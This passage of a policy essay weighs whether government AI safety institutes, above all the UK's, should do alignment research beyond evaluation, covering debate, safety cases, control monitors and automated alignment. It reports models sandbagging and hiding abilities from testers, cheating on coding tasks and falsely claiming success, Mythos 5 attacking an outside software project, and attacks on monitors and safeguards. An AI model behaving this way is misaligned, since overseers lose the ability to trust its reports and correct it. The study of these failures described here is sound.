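The parent body explains part of the pattern. NIST has spent more than a century on measurement and voluntary standards, so an AI center inside it will naturally produce test methods and guidelines. France's LNE is also a measurement laboratory. Canada's institute funds researchers and works with an organisation whose purpose is to do so. DARPA and the National Science Foundation also work mainly by funding outsiders, so it isn't surprising that American alignment research went to universities.

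But the parent can't be the whole explanation, because the US center has always been in NIST, yet its mandate changed with the administration. Money matters too. The UK has the largest budget in the table and the widest range of work, and a government with a tenth of that money might choose testing because it is cheaper. With only ten institutes, nobody can separate the effects of parent, budget and politics with much confidence.

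Smaller countries also have reason to share the work. The weblog hey.paris points out that Australia imports its frontier models, so its institute may be testing systems that are already on sale around the world, which the weblog calls "less prevention than documentation". It recommends that Australia specialise, for example in how imported models cope with regional accents, Indigenous names and local rules. This is a good argument for dividing evaluation work among countries, but a weaker one for dividing alignment research, because a better training method found in London or Toronto would help Australians even if their own institute had never worked on it. Paying into someone else's fund may therefore be the cheapest way for a small country to take part.

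### What the institutes have agreed on

The institutes' joint organisation was founded in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to hey.paris, the members may have dropped the word "safety" to keep the United States in the network. The new name fairly describes the work that all the members do.

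In July 2026 the members met in Seoul, and around the same time they completed their first guidance on best practice. As UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains, it is meant for third-party evaluators, meaning testers who are independent of the developer, and it complements guidelines that NIST had already drafted. It covers four subjects:

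- deciding what an evaluation is for, and choosing benchmarks that suit the purpose
- making results comparable, both in how testers run the model and in how they score its answers
- improving the set-up until the model performs as well as it can
- keeping proper logs and finding errors in the tests

Comparable test results are hard to produce. Two institutes can give the same model the same questions and get different scores because one let it reason for longer. Measuring a model's best performance is even harder if the model may be sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, which is a problem for even the simplest tests.

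The French institute published an essay alongside the guidance on evaluating with limited time, access and computing power. It advises evaluators to ask first what decision a test will inform and which results would change that decision, and to begin with light tests that show whether deeper ones are worthwhile. The Canadian institute's essay argued for publishing as much as possible about methods, except details that would help an attacker or let test questions leak into training data. Both essays assume that institutes produce measurements for others to act on.

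None of the four subjects in the network's joint guidance is alignment research, but this is only weak evidence that the members think such research is a mistake. The UK is a member and runs the largest alignment programme of any institute. Joint guidance also has to suit the members with the smallest budget and the narrowest mandate, so it covers what all the members have in common. UK AISI writes that trust in AI depends on understanding "why AI systems behave as they do", which better test procedures alone cannot explain. The network's next guidance will focus particularly on what AI agents can do.

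### Research priorities in the Singapore Consensus

Scientists produced a longer list of research priorities at a May 2026 meeting in Singapore, which brought together more than 100 people from 13 countries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), published that July, sorts the research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling them once they are in use, and preparing society for failures. The last area now has its own heading because misuse and malfunctions had increased despite efforts to prevent them.

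This scheme clearly includes alignment research. Casper and Mindermann define alignment as creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values, and they list methods for preventing flattery as well as measuring it. They also consider it critical to have evaluations and alignment methods that still work when a model can tell it is being tested. Developers now use AI systems to supervise other AI systems, so another priority is finding out whether those supervisors can be trusted.

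People from the UK, Korean and Japanese institutes and the EU AI Office contributed to the research agenda, but nobody from the US center is listed. They contributed as individuals, which does not commit their governments to anything. Still, experts at several institutes with measurement mandates put their names to an agenda much wider than their own jobs.

The document does not settle who should do the work. Casper and Mindermann call for both public and private investment, and they look for areas where rivals can cooperate without giving up much, as Boeing and Airbus do when they share safety information. Their examples are risk evaluations, risk-management standards and some ways of verifying that a system or a company does what it should. A new training method is harder to share if it also improves a product, which may be one reason governments find it easier to cooperate on tests.

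Some problems need wider use of existing methods more than they need new research. Casper and Mindermann say these methods could have prevented many recent incidents if developers had had stronger reasons to use them. For example, the science of keeping sexual abuse material out of AI systems is fairly mature, and the main gaps are in common standards, adoption, and safeguards that users can't easily remove. An institute in a standards body is well placed to help with the first two. It can do much less about a model that hides its aims from testers, because no one has a reliable method to standardise.

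## How did the UK institute's move into alignment research go?

When Geoffrey Irving joined the UK institute in April 2024, most of its technical work was testing models for dangerous capabilities and checking how well their safeguards held. Irving had led research teams at OpenAI and DeepMind. In *Why I joined AISI*, he recalls asking before he took the job what he would do there if other people already had evaluations covered. Someone replied "What do you think?", and he filled a whiteboard with topics.

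He soon spent most of his time on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. According to the AI Security Institute (AISI), a safety case needs a precise claim about what "safe" means, some evidence, and an argument that links the two. In August 2024 AISI reasoned that a simple case was enough for the models of the time because they lacked the abilities needed to escape human control. Capability tests could show this, but would not be enough for a much stronger model.

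Writing a safety case shows which evidence is missing. In one sketch, the institute argued that a hypothetical AI agent working inside an AI company would not leak sensitive information. The argument depended on three claims: that the testers had brought out the model's full ability to steal data, that the protections would work as well in real use as in the test, and that the developer had extrapolated cautiously from the results. If a model might be hiding its abilities, running more of the same tests cannot fully support the first claim. The safety cases therefore gave the institute a list of research problems, many of them in alignment.

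In March 2025 the institute announced that it would "conduct and fund" research into solutions. AISI's *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* cites the fast growth of that gap as the reason. The institute was hiring for three teams. The first worked on safeguards, which are not designed to withstand a model that is trying to get around them. The second worked on AI control, which uses monitoring and restrictions meant to withstand even such a model. The institute thought control would stop working reliably above some level of capability, because human auditors could no longer keep up, so a third team would work on alignment.

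In its research agenda of May 2025, UK AISI wrote that it favoured work on severe risks, and on solutions "best delivered by a government backed research organisation". It expected to have influence by informing officials, turning findings into international standards, and acting as an independent technical partner to developers. These are good reasons for a state to do some kind of research, but they would justify evaluation just as well. The case for alignment in particular was that nobody had a reliable way to stop a sufficiently capable system from getting around its safeguards and causing harm.

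### Debate and the problem of honesty

The alignment team first worked on making AI systems honest, because a deceptive system could hide what its overseers needed to know. People could also use an honest system for further alignment research with less fear of sabotage.

Training usually rewards answers that people judge to be good. This stops working when people can't judge the answers. Suppose a model writes 50,000 lines of code and reports that the code is secure. A reviewer without time to read it all may reward a false report. Scalable oversight refers to ways of rewarding the right behaviour when the work is too complex for people to judge efficiently.

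The team's main candidate was debate, which Irving and colleagues had proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue in front of a weaker judge. For example, one maintains that a program is secure, and the other points to a line where it isn't. They argue about that line, then perhaps about one assumption behind it, until the disagreement is small enough for the judge to settle without reading the rest of the code. Training rewards the winner, so if it is easier to expose a lie than to defend one, the debaters should learn to be honest.

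A dishonest debater can spread a false claim over so many plausible steps that its opponent can't find the bad one. This is the "obfuscated arguments" problem. In its formal version, the work needed to build such an argument grows polynomially with the size of the problem, while the work needed to refute it grows exponentially. For a problem of size 50, for example, work that grows with the square of the size takes 2,500 steps, while work that doubles with each unit takes about a quadrillion. In 2025 the team was optimistic about a solution, though it might require strict stability assumptions, meaning roughly that small errors about the parts must not overturn the answer to the whole.

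Debate was also only one part of the plan. The institute had divided alignment into problems that different specialists could work on separately:

- **Oversight:** training has to reward honest answers, including those that people can't check directly.
- **Exploration:** the model has to try enough strategies during training to discover the honest one.
- **Worst cases:** the errors that remain must not follow a pattern. A model that is wrong once in 10,000 answers may be tolerable if the errors are random, but not if they all occur when it could do serious damage.

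The team wanted to connect these parts with what it called an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that if training has converged, or settled, the resulting system has some property such as honesty. Experiments would have to show that real training gets close enough to convergence, and the institute acknowledged that it needed experimental results before anyone could rely on its arguments.

### Why automating alignment research may fail

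Many developers hope that AI systems will do much of the remaining alignment research. The institute was interested too, but noted in its agenda that an honest AI researcher could still be wrong. A year later, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) developed this point into the alignment team's best-known warning in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps gather evidence that the next is safe. Even if none of the agents is scheming, the plan could still produce a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong.

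The argument starts from a difference between crisp and fuzzy tasks. Checking a proof is crisp, because experts can agree on whether it is correct. Deciding what an experiment on a small model implies about a much more powerful one is fuzzy, and people may be systematically bad at it. Alignment involves many fuzzy judgements because researchers have to rely on indirect evidence. They can't safely give a powerful model the chance to cause a catastrophe and watch what it does.

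Bowkis and colleagues expect the mistakes of AI agents to be harder to find than those of human researchers. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test to the model taking it. Later experiments usually expose a bad result in physics, but an error in alignment research might only come to light after a company has released a dangerous system.

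Even if every paper is correct, readers can also overestimate the papers' combined weight when they share an assumption. Suppose someone starts with even odds that a model is scheming and reads ten papers that each double the odds that it is honest. If the papers are independent, the odds of honesty rise to 1,024 to 1. But if all ten depend on the same assumption, they may provide little more evidence than one paper, which would leave the odds closer to 2 to 1. AI agents that share weights and training data are especially likely to produce evidence with hidden connections like this.

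Debate doesn't solve this, because it breaks a claim into the steps of a deductive argument, whereas a safety assessment combines many uncertain, related judgements. The team deserves credit for publishing this conclusion, since Irving, the paper's last author, had helped invent debate.

How worried to be depends on how well today's errors predict later ones. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 percent of samples. They concede that many errors like these are still fairly easy to catch. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026) gives some grounds for optimism, but it covers ten failures that benchmarks or automated audits can measure. Its discussion of limitations cites Bowkis and colleagues and says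 the result may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. So the two papers are compatible, and the problem remains open for that kind of research.

### Filtering training data and rephrasing questions

The institute also worked on mitigations outside the alignment team, and some of that work was much closer to practical use. One project dealt with open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Developers can't recall these models, and users can often stop them from refusing dangerous requests with a little further training.

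In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent such models from learning dangerous biology in the first place. The researchers came from the institute, the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a nonprofit that builds open models, and first released the study in August 2025. They removed text about biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses from the training data, trained models of about 7 billion parameters from scratch, and then tried to teach them the missing knowledge. The filtered models did badly on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons, and resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile retraining on 300 million tokens, or fragments of text. Filtering did not harm their general abilities.

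This is a strong result for models of that size, which are far smaller than frontier models. It is less clear how well filtering would resist an attacker who has more data or who gives the model the missing documents. UK AISI's October 2026 study adds to the doubt. It found that further training might undo the filtering in open-weight protein models, which learn from biological data instead of ordinary text. This substantially qualifies the first result, whose durability had made filtering so attractive for open models.

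The other project, *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), studied flattery by varying how a user put the same idea to a chatbot: as a question or a statement, with more or less certainty, in the first person or not, and as a claim or its denial. It tested 440 prompt variations on models including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5. The models flattered users much more in response to statements than to questions, and more still as the user sounded more certain. "Will this plan make money?" is therefore a better way to get advice than "I'm sure this plan will make money."

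The researchers then had models turn a user's statement into a question before answering it. This worked more reliably than telling the model not to be sycophantic, according to a summary of the work by Dubois and colleagues. Science in Parliament's *Why Asking Better Questions Can Improve AI Chatbot Answers* reports that rephrasing cut agreement bias by 24 percent. The model still tends to flatter, and most of the bias remains. But the fix takes little effort, and an outside body can develop it without access to a model's weights.

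### Have developers used the results?

The clearest signs that developers use UK AISI's work concern its tests and attacks. UK AISI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have cited AgentHarm, its benchmark for whether AI agents carry out malicious requests. It also reports that it tested early versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a set of filters against misuse. It says developers' safety teams have adopted its principles for evaluating safeguards, but does not name the teams.

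Control has also progressed. According to Irving's *Reflections on AISI*, no developer had control measures when the institute began this research. By 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic were running monitors that review what their AI agents have done. The institute published a stress test of this type of monitoring in December 2025, and in July 2026 it described its attacks on the monitors that companies use internally. The institute was plainly involved in improving these monitors, though the companies might well have built them anyway.

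There is less evidence that developers have used filtering. In a discussion on *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, one participant worried that companies were treating it as a robust solution. Another asked which companies, having seen little about it from developers of open models. Developers don't publish everything they do in training, so some may have used filtering without saying so. The theoretical work on debate was further from use. In June 2026, several people who had led it wrote that they knew of no single approach highly likely to succeed.

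### The departures

They wrote this while announcing a new organisation outside government. Irving, by then the institute's Chief Scientist, had said in May that he would leave to return to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons, and that he would start a nonprofit. He called the institute his favourite job to date, said he would keep advising it, and invited experienced researchers to apply for his post.

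On 10 June, Jacob Pfau, a member of the alignment team, announced the launch of an organisation first called Sequent and now called Resolution. Its founders include Irving, Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts from the UK institute, and four people from Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn. More researchers from the institute's alignment team were to join them. Resolution plans to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, with a large office in Berkeley and some people working remotely from London, Melbourne and elsewhere.

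Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, then awarded Resolution $160 million, of which $108 million is the base grant and $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing power Resolution needs. According to Resolution, the process took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. The total is larger than the institute's annual budget for all its work, though the two aren't directly comparable because the grant is a one-off.

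The new organisation is continuing much of the institute's research, including debate and asymptotic guarantees. It is also investing heavily in automation, even though two of its founders had helped write the warning about automated alignment a month earlier. They argue that checking research ideas with mathematical theory as well as experiments should catch more of the false progress, but say they are not confident that this will work in time.

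The institute's top management changed during the same months. In August, Henry de Zoete became director and the interim director, Adam Beaumont, returned to the intelligence agency GCHQ, as UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reports. Jade Leung, the Chief Technology Officer, stepped back from full-time work at the end of September for personal reasons and became Vice-Chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Neither Beaumont nor Leung went to Resolution.

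### What is left of the alignment team?

The institute still has people working on alignment, but its focus seems to have shifted from designing methods towards testing models and analysing risks. In August 2026 the website for its grant scheme, *The Alignment Project*, offered grant holders support from "AISI's Alignment team". It also said that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026.

AISI's *Current openings at AI Security Institute*, from October, lists eight vacancies. The only one under "Alignment" is to lead work on risk modelling and mitigations for AI agents. An earlier AISI advertisement says the work involves describing in detail how people might lose control of an AI system, then turning those scenarios into specifications for the institute's testers. Some projects could include developing mitigations. This research is useful, but very different from proving that debate leads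 to honesty.

A second vacancy is for the Alignment Red Team, which tests models for misalignment. Its researchers investigated Mythos 5 in October, so the institute could still detect and explain bad behaviour after the founders of Resolution had left. The institute's Model Transparency team was also recruiting in June and had just reported on whether AI systems will become harder to oversee. Vacancies are a poor measure of a team's size, since a full team and a shrinking one may both have none. But the institute was also inviting expressions of interest in a Research Director post, so it had not given up on senior scientific leadership.

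### A loss to government or a seedbed for the field?

On one reading, the British state built up rare expertise and then lost much of it within about a year of publishing its research agenda. Irving's departure affects evaluation and policy advice as well as debate theory. He estimates that by the end he spent only about 20 percent of his time on alignment and the rest advising across the institute's research. The institute has to oversee about 60 alignment grants with fewer of the people who chose them. It also can't direct Resolution's work or require Resolution's staff to brief ministers.

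On the other reading, the institute did what a public research body should do when a field is small. It gave researchers time to map neglected problems, and they have now taken that work to an organisation with more money for it. Resolution's founders say the earlier collaboration between the institute's alignment team and Timaeus was one of the main reasons they joined forces. They also intend to publish openly by default, which would let the British government use the results without paying for them.

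The seedbed reading needs some caution because Irving had worked on debate for years before entering government and might have founded something similar without the institute, and because most of Resolution's results are still to come. The loss reading is weaker if the institute fills the senior posts and Irving's advisory role proves substantial.

Irving wrote that some of the institute's research was good because it was inside government, and some because the institute was an independent organisation full of talented people. The theory of debate, which has moved to Berkeley, seems to belong mainly in the second group. It needed neither secret information nor official powers, so it can probably continue just as well there, though advising ministers on what a new model's test results mean is much harder to do from outside government.

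## Why might an institute keep to evaluation?

In early 2025 the US institute could have lost nearly all its staff. On the first day of the Trump administration, the government's personnel office suggested that agencies consider firing "probationary" employees, who are mostly recent hires and easy to dismiss. Almost everyone at the institute was on probation. The threat passed, but it prompted Dean Ball to argue in Hyperdimensional for keeping the institute and giving it more money. Ball wanted the government to be able to find out whether frontier models could cause catastrophes "in the hands of determined malicious actors". The institute already had the experts and the agreements with developers, so he saw no point in closing it and rebuilding it elsewhere.

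This is a good reason to have an evaluator, but not to rule out alignment research. Ball also wrote that a government's job includes "assessing and mitigating" dangers such as biological weapons and large cyber-attacks, which leaves some room for work on remedies.

Published arguments that an institute should refuse to do alignment research are hard to find. The UK institute's critics in Parliament, campaign groups and the press mostly complain that it has too little power, has moved too close to the defence establishment or neglects everyday harms. The case for keeping to evaluation therefore has to draw on writing about related questions, which suggests four arguments, about neutrality, focus, duplication and mission creep.

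### Neutrality

Suppose the UK institute invents a training method that makes models less prone to the self-serving reasoning it found in Mythos 5. One developer adopts the method, another uses its own, and the institute tests both companies' models. If the first company's model does badly, the institute has to publish a result that embarrasses its own researchers. If the second company's model does badly, that company can accuse the institute of favouring its own method. In 2024 the AI Security Institute wrote that outside testers often owe their legitimacy to their "independence and absence of conflicts of interest", and an institute would give up some of that independence by developing its own method.

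The problem can arise even if everyone is honest. People who design a fix for one kind of failure tend to test for that kind. The method may then score well on the institute's tests even though neither the method nor the tests cover some other kind of failure.

British parliamentarians have raised related worries, though not about alignment methods. In 2024 a Lords committee called for stronger governance in the science department and in regulators to reduce the risk of "inadvertent regulatory capture and groupthink", according to IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Report Urges UK Government to Reevaluate AI Safety Focus*. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister about ARIA, a public body that funds research, much of it related to AI. ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, had taken what Onwurah described as a global lobbying role with Anthropic and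 intended to stay on at ARIA. In the letter, she called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked whether some conflicts are too serious to manage through recusal (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

That case involves a private employer, whereas an institute testing its own method would have only its reputation at stake. Even so, the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists Anthropic and Amazon as partners in the Alignment Project, so the institute's alignment work already brings it closer to companies with an interest in the results.

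The best reply is that a useful tester is never completely neutral. In 2024 the institute already wanted to be a "constructive partner" to developers, who could use its feedback to strengthen their safeguards. If it tells a developer about a flaw in a filter and later tests the repaired filter, it is partly judging its own advice. Few people would want it to keep quiet about the flaw. The institute can also limit the conflict by publishing its methods in full, taking no royalties, and asking another country's institute to test any model that uses those methods. Separating the inventors from the testers would be harder, because in a small organisation the same people tend to do both jobs, as they did in the sabotage tests and the Mythos 5 investigation.

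Loss of neutrality is a serious objection to an institute designing training methods that developers then adopt, because the institute would have a product to defend. The objection is much weaker for research on detecting concealed behaviour or explaining its causes, which creates no such product.

### Would a separate regulator remove the conflict?

A Commons committee has proposed a regulator separate from the UK institute. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety. They include the lack of legal powers to obtain access to models and to restrict or halt a release, and the lack of independent checks on developers' safety claims. Two months earlier, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) had found that many regulators deal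 with some harms from AI but "no single body co-ordinates" their work.

If the institute had invented a training method, a separate regulator with no stake in it could decide whether a model trained that way was safe enough to release. But the regulator would still need evidence, and the obvious supplier is the institute, which would have a conflict of interest when it wrote the test report. A regulator with its own experts could spot a slanted report, but it would have to recruit them from the same small pool, and quite possibly from the institute.

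The regulator could deal with this in at least two ways. It could run its own tests, which would leave the institute free to do research but would require a second testing staff. Or it could use the institute's tests for most models and commission someone else to test any model that relies on a method the institute designed. The second option is cheaper and would probably be enough while such methods are rare. It gets harder if most developers adopt one of the institute's methods, because every important test then needs an outside tester.

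Giving enforcement powers to a separate regulator would weaken the neutrality argument, though it would still have some force. Giving those powers to the institute itself would strengthen the argument. If the institute could block a company's product and had also designed an alternative to that company's safety method, it would have a conflict of interest that openness could not easily fix. So Parliament's choice about who gets enforcement powers affects how much alignment research the institute can reasonably do.

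The committee was also careful with the institute because it wants to protect voluntary cooperation and access to talent, to which it attributes the institute's work so far. Some developers might talk less freely to a body that could later penalise them.

### Focus

Nobody has finished developing tests for frontier models. In 2024 the institute acknowledged it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to bring out the most a model could do for a determined user. It usually ran each red-teaming scenario only once, and studies with human volunteers took too long to cover every danger. It hoped eventually to test models at intervals during training as well as before release, which would require many more tests.

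Tests also become too easy as models improve. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a ministerial statement to Parliament, Narayan (2026) reported that the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. The most recent models were well ahead of that trend. At that rate, task length grows about fivefold in a year, so if a one-hour task is hard for this year's models, evaluators will need a five-hour task next year. They have to write the new task, check that it is solvable, and find out how long it takes a skilled person.

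The same statement lists the UK institute, along with OpenAI and Anthropic, among the organisations that had reported AI agents doing things their operators never intended. A critic could fairly say that an institute whose tests let agents loose on the internet should fix its testing before it takes on other work.

An institute may do better work if its remit is narrow, though few people make this argument about alignment research in particular. An Australian reader who commented on Ball's essay preferred a narrow institute because "focused orgs are more likely to succeed at their tasks". Ball thought the US institute might help others build tests for hospitals and businesses, but even he did not expect it to write tests for every use of AI. Even an institute that only evaluates is short of staff, and each researcher who moves to alignment leaves some testing undone.

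That conclusion assumes researchers are interchangeable, and they often aren't. A mathematician who works on debate might not be good at simulating cyber-attacks, and might not join an institute that offered only testing. Geoffrey Irving joined to do more than evaluations but ended up spending most of his time advising across the institute, so the wider remit probably brought in expertise that the evaluators used.

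Lack of access to models, rather than lack of staff, sometimes limits testing. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that a committee of MPs found in 2024 that the institute had been unable to get some developers' models before release. More testers would not have helped it test those models.

The institute's own view of the danger is also a reason not to work only on measurement. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, read MPs part of a letter from the institute, reproduced in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne 2026). While stressing its uncertainty, the institute wrote that capabilities could advance "faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Better tests would measure that gap, but closing it requires better methods of oversight and control. An institute has some interest in describing problems it would like to work on, but developers had also told Burnham that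 they were worried.

Of the four arguments, the one about focus depends most on numbers. If the institute is putting off urgent tests because its best engineers are running alignment experiments, it should move them back to testing. If the alignment researchers would otherwise have gone to a company or a nonprofit, keeping them mainly takes money and managers' time away from testing.

### Duplication

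Developers have alignment teams, and Resolution now has ample money to continue much of the UK institute's theoretical work, so a finance minister could reasonably ask why the public should pay for more. When the institute chose what to evaluate in 2024, it favoured areas where government had special expertise and where it would not duplicate others' work. The same criteria count against starting another programme on debate in London while several of the people who know most about it are working on it elsewhere.

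The duplication argument also has few public advocates, perhaps because people more often complain that there is too little alignment research. But the argument has become stronger since the institute started its alignment team. At that time, the institute could plausibly say that hardly anyone else was working on some of these problems, which is harder to say now.

When the British government founded its AI safety institute, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology accepted that developers might do their own safety research, but objected that there was "no common standard in quality or consistency". A company that sells a model also decides what to study, what to publish and how to describe the results. A second study of the same question by someone with no commercial interest in the answer is therefore useful even if it finds the same thing.

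After the July incident, for example, Anthropic and the institute both investigated why Mythos 5 had attacked an outsider's software project. In a sense they duplicated each other's work. But Anthropic would have looked better if the test's set-up was at fault, and the institute would have looked better if the model was. Because both investigated, outsiders can compare their accounts.

So duplication is a reason to choose research carefully. It counts against competing with a well-funded nonprofit on the same theory, but not against checking a developer's explanation of its own model's behaviour, because the developer can't independently check its own explanation.

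### Mission creep

Ball's essay offers the best evidence that a broad remit can endanger an institute. He called the Biden administration's definition of AI safety "hopelessly broad", since it ran from biased algorithms and misinformation to the end of humanity. He wrote that this made effective policy impossible and the subject partisan. Many people in Washington came to believe that the US institute was trying to make AI "woke" or censor it, although Ball had not seen it publish anything of the kind. These associations with the word "safety" put the institute's real work at risk.

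Expanding beyond evaluation could also weaken constitutional accountability. If officials gradually add research programmes that no minister chose and Parliament never discussed, nobody can easily say whether the institute is doing its job or who should answer for a failure.

The UK institute's history only partly fits this description. Its founding document gave it a role in "supporting research", and ministers have since endorsed alignment work in Parliament. In January 2026 a minister told the Lords that the government was backing the Alignment Project, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026). In June another minister said that the institute was looking closely at alignment and that the government was supporting this "in particular", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Neither minister made clear whether the institute's own staff should design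 training methods or only investigate models and pay outsiders.

The remit has also shrunk in places. DIGIT reported that after the renaming in February 2025, the institute would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech, while a new team took up criminal misuse. Parliament had little part in this. The science secretary at the time explained the new name to Onwurah in a letter (Kyle, 2025) ten days after announcing it at a security conference in Munich. The AI Now Institute publicly criticised the change, but for another reason. Its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* objected to the safety institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, which it saw as a turn towards military and security uses of AI.

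This suggests that ministers can change an institute's direction quickly whether or not it does alignment research. A published remit would be a better protection than a narrow one if it stated which kinds of research staff may do and required ministers to tell Parliament before changing it. A government could then approve work on the causes of misbehaviour but not work on new training methods, or approve both, and MPs could hold it to that decision.

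### Does testing need legal force more than a wider remit?

Most of the UK institute's recent critics are more concerned with what happens to its findings than with what it studies. Ros Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, an article in *The House* magazine, describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow louder.

In the House of Lords in June 2026, one peer said that the institute had found ways around the protections on Fable 5 and Mythos before their launch, including weaknesses that might let someone extract instructions for making dangerous substances. Anthropic released the model regardless. The peer called voluntary cooperation "wholly insufficient at this level of capability" and asked for a law that would let the institute delay or prevent a launch.

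The minister did not dispute the findings. She replied that the institute had tested the models, that the government had worked with the National Cyber Security Centre to advise companies and regulators, and that regulators in each sector were best placed to deal with the risks. When another peer asked whether the government had checked that Anthropic was fixing the weakness, she said only that the institute gives developers feedback and publishes its findings so that people can act on them.

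Whether Anthropic was wrong to release the model depends on how much skill and time the attack took, and on whether the instructions would have helped anyone who couldn't find them elsewhere. But no British official had the power to make that judgement for the company. The Commons committee likewise warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee "action when public and company safety assessments differ".

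In this case, more alignment research would have made no difference. The testers had found the weakness and the developer could work on a fix, but the government had no way to insist on one before the launch. For safeguards against misuse, then, legal power probably matters more than a wider remit.

Misalignment is different because a regulator can block a model without anyone learning how to train one that behaves better. A regulator with the power to stop releases could have kept Mythos 5 off the market after the July incident, and that might have given Anthropic a stronger reason to find out how. But if the developer didn't know how, the regulator could only choose between holding the model back indefinitely and accepting the risk. Legal power makes research into remedies more useful, since a regulator can then require a remedy that works.

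The institute might also lose some goodwill if it gained new powers. The minister told the Lords that it had early access to models because developers respected it. A legal right of access would make that respect less essential, but testers would still depend on engineers to explain how a system works. The risk of losing goodwill is another reason to give the power to a separate regulator.

The government had not chosen by the autumn. When the committee opened its inquiry, its chair, Liam Byrne, said officials had admitted that the government "has still not decided how or when it will act" (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). Burnham's four principles of 30 November include independent checks on developers, possibly by experts working inside the companies, but the principles are only a starting point for international talks.

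### Outside auditors

In the United States, a private body may eventually do some of the checking. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (July 2026), the AI industry and the administration could soon converge on a regulator modelled on FINRA, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers under government supervision. Whether it worked would depend on its design.

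A regulator of this kind could require developers to hire outside auditors. Whether a government would still need its own testers depends on what the auditors could check.

Good private auditors could make some government testing unnecessary. They could check that a company ran the tests it promised, kept proper records and restricted access to its weights, which would leave government testers more time for harder questions. But an audit of internal controls mainly shows whether a company follows its procedures. It can't show that the procedures would catch a model that hides its abilities, and private auditors don't usually have the secret weapons information that some government tests rely on.

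The public may also not see all of an outside auditor's results. Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence that an evaluator had published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. A company may have good reasons to redact a report, but readers can't tell whether it removed a trade secret or an embarrassing result. If a public institute could repeat some of the auditors' tests, everyone would have more reason to trust the rest. Outside auditors would therefore probably make public testing more necessary, at least at first.

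If outside auditors became good at routine evaluation, a government that leaves alignment research to outsiders because they already do it would have the same reason to leave them routine tests. Its own institute would then be most useful for running tests that require state secrets, checking the auditors, and working on the unsolved problem of how to test a model that detects it is being tested.

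## Does an institute need its own alignment experts to judge others' work?

An institute that leaves alignment research to outsiders still has to judge what they produce. The smart-buyer argument holds that it can't do this well without alignment researchers of its own. The argument has four steps:

1. Whatever its remit, an institute has to check developers' safety claims, choose which outside research deserves public money, and advise ministers.
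2. These jobs take tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that people have but can't fully write down.
3. People gain that knowledge by doing research, and it goes stale when they stop.
4. So the institute should employ people who do alignment research, even if nobody ever uses their results.

Few people dispute the first step. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote in November 2026 that Britain would have to "retain, resource and constantly refresh" its capabilities at the frontier of AI. The second and third are more doubtful.

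Suppose a developer reports that its monitoring software caught 95 of 100 sabotage attempts by an AI agent. Any careful reader can ask who devised the attempts and how many false alarms there were. Someone who has spent months attacking such monitors will also have a sense of whether the attempts were any good and which obvious ones are missing. That sense is harder to put into a checklist than the reader's questions are, and it can be learned only partly from published papers, because researchers tend to leave out most of what didn't work.

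### Absorptive capacity

The theory behind the second and third steps comes from the study of companies. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) define a firm's absorptive capacity as its ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and apply it. This ability depends largely on what the firm already knows, and firms often build it as a by-product of their own research. Brief exposure to a subject isn't enough. In one experiment they cite, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students who started with LISP.

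This would explain why firms pay for basic research that their rivals can read for free, since doing the research keeps their own scientists able to understand later discoveries, whoever makes them. Cohen and Levinthal also describe "lockout", in which a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field no longer notices signs that the field has become important, and catching up gets more expensive the longer it waits. By analogy, an institute that closed its alignment team might not know when to reopen it.

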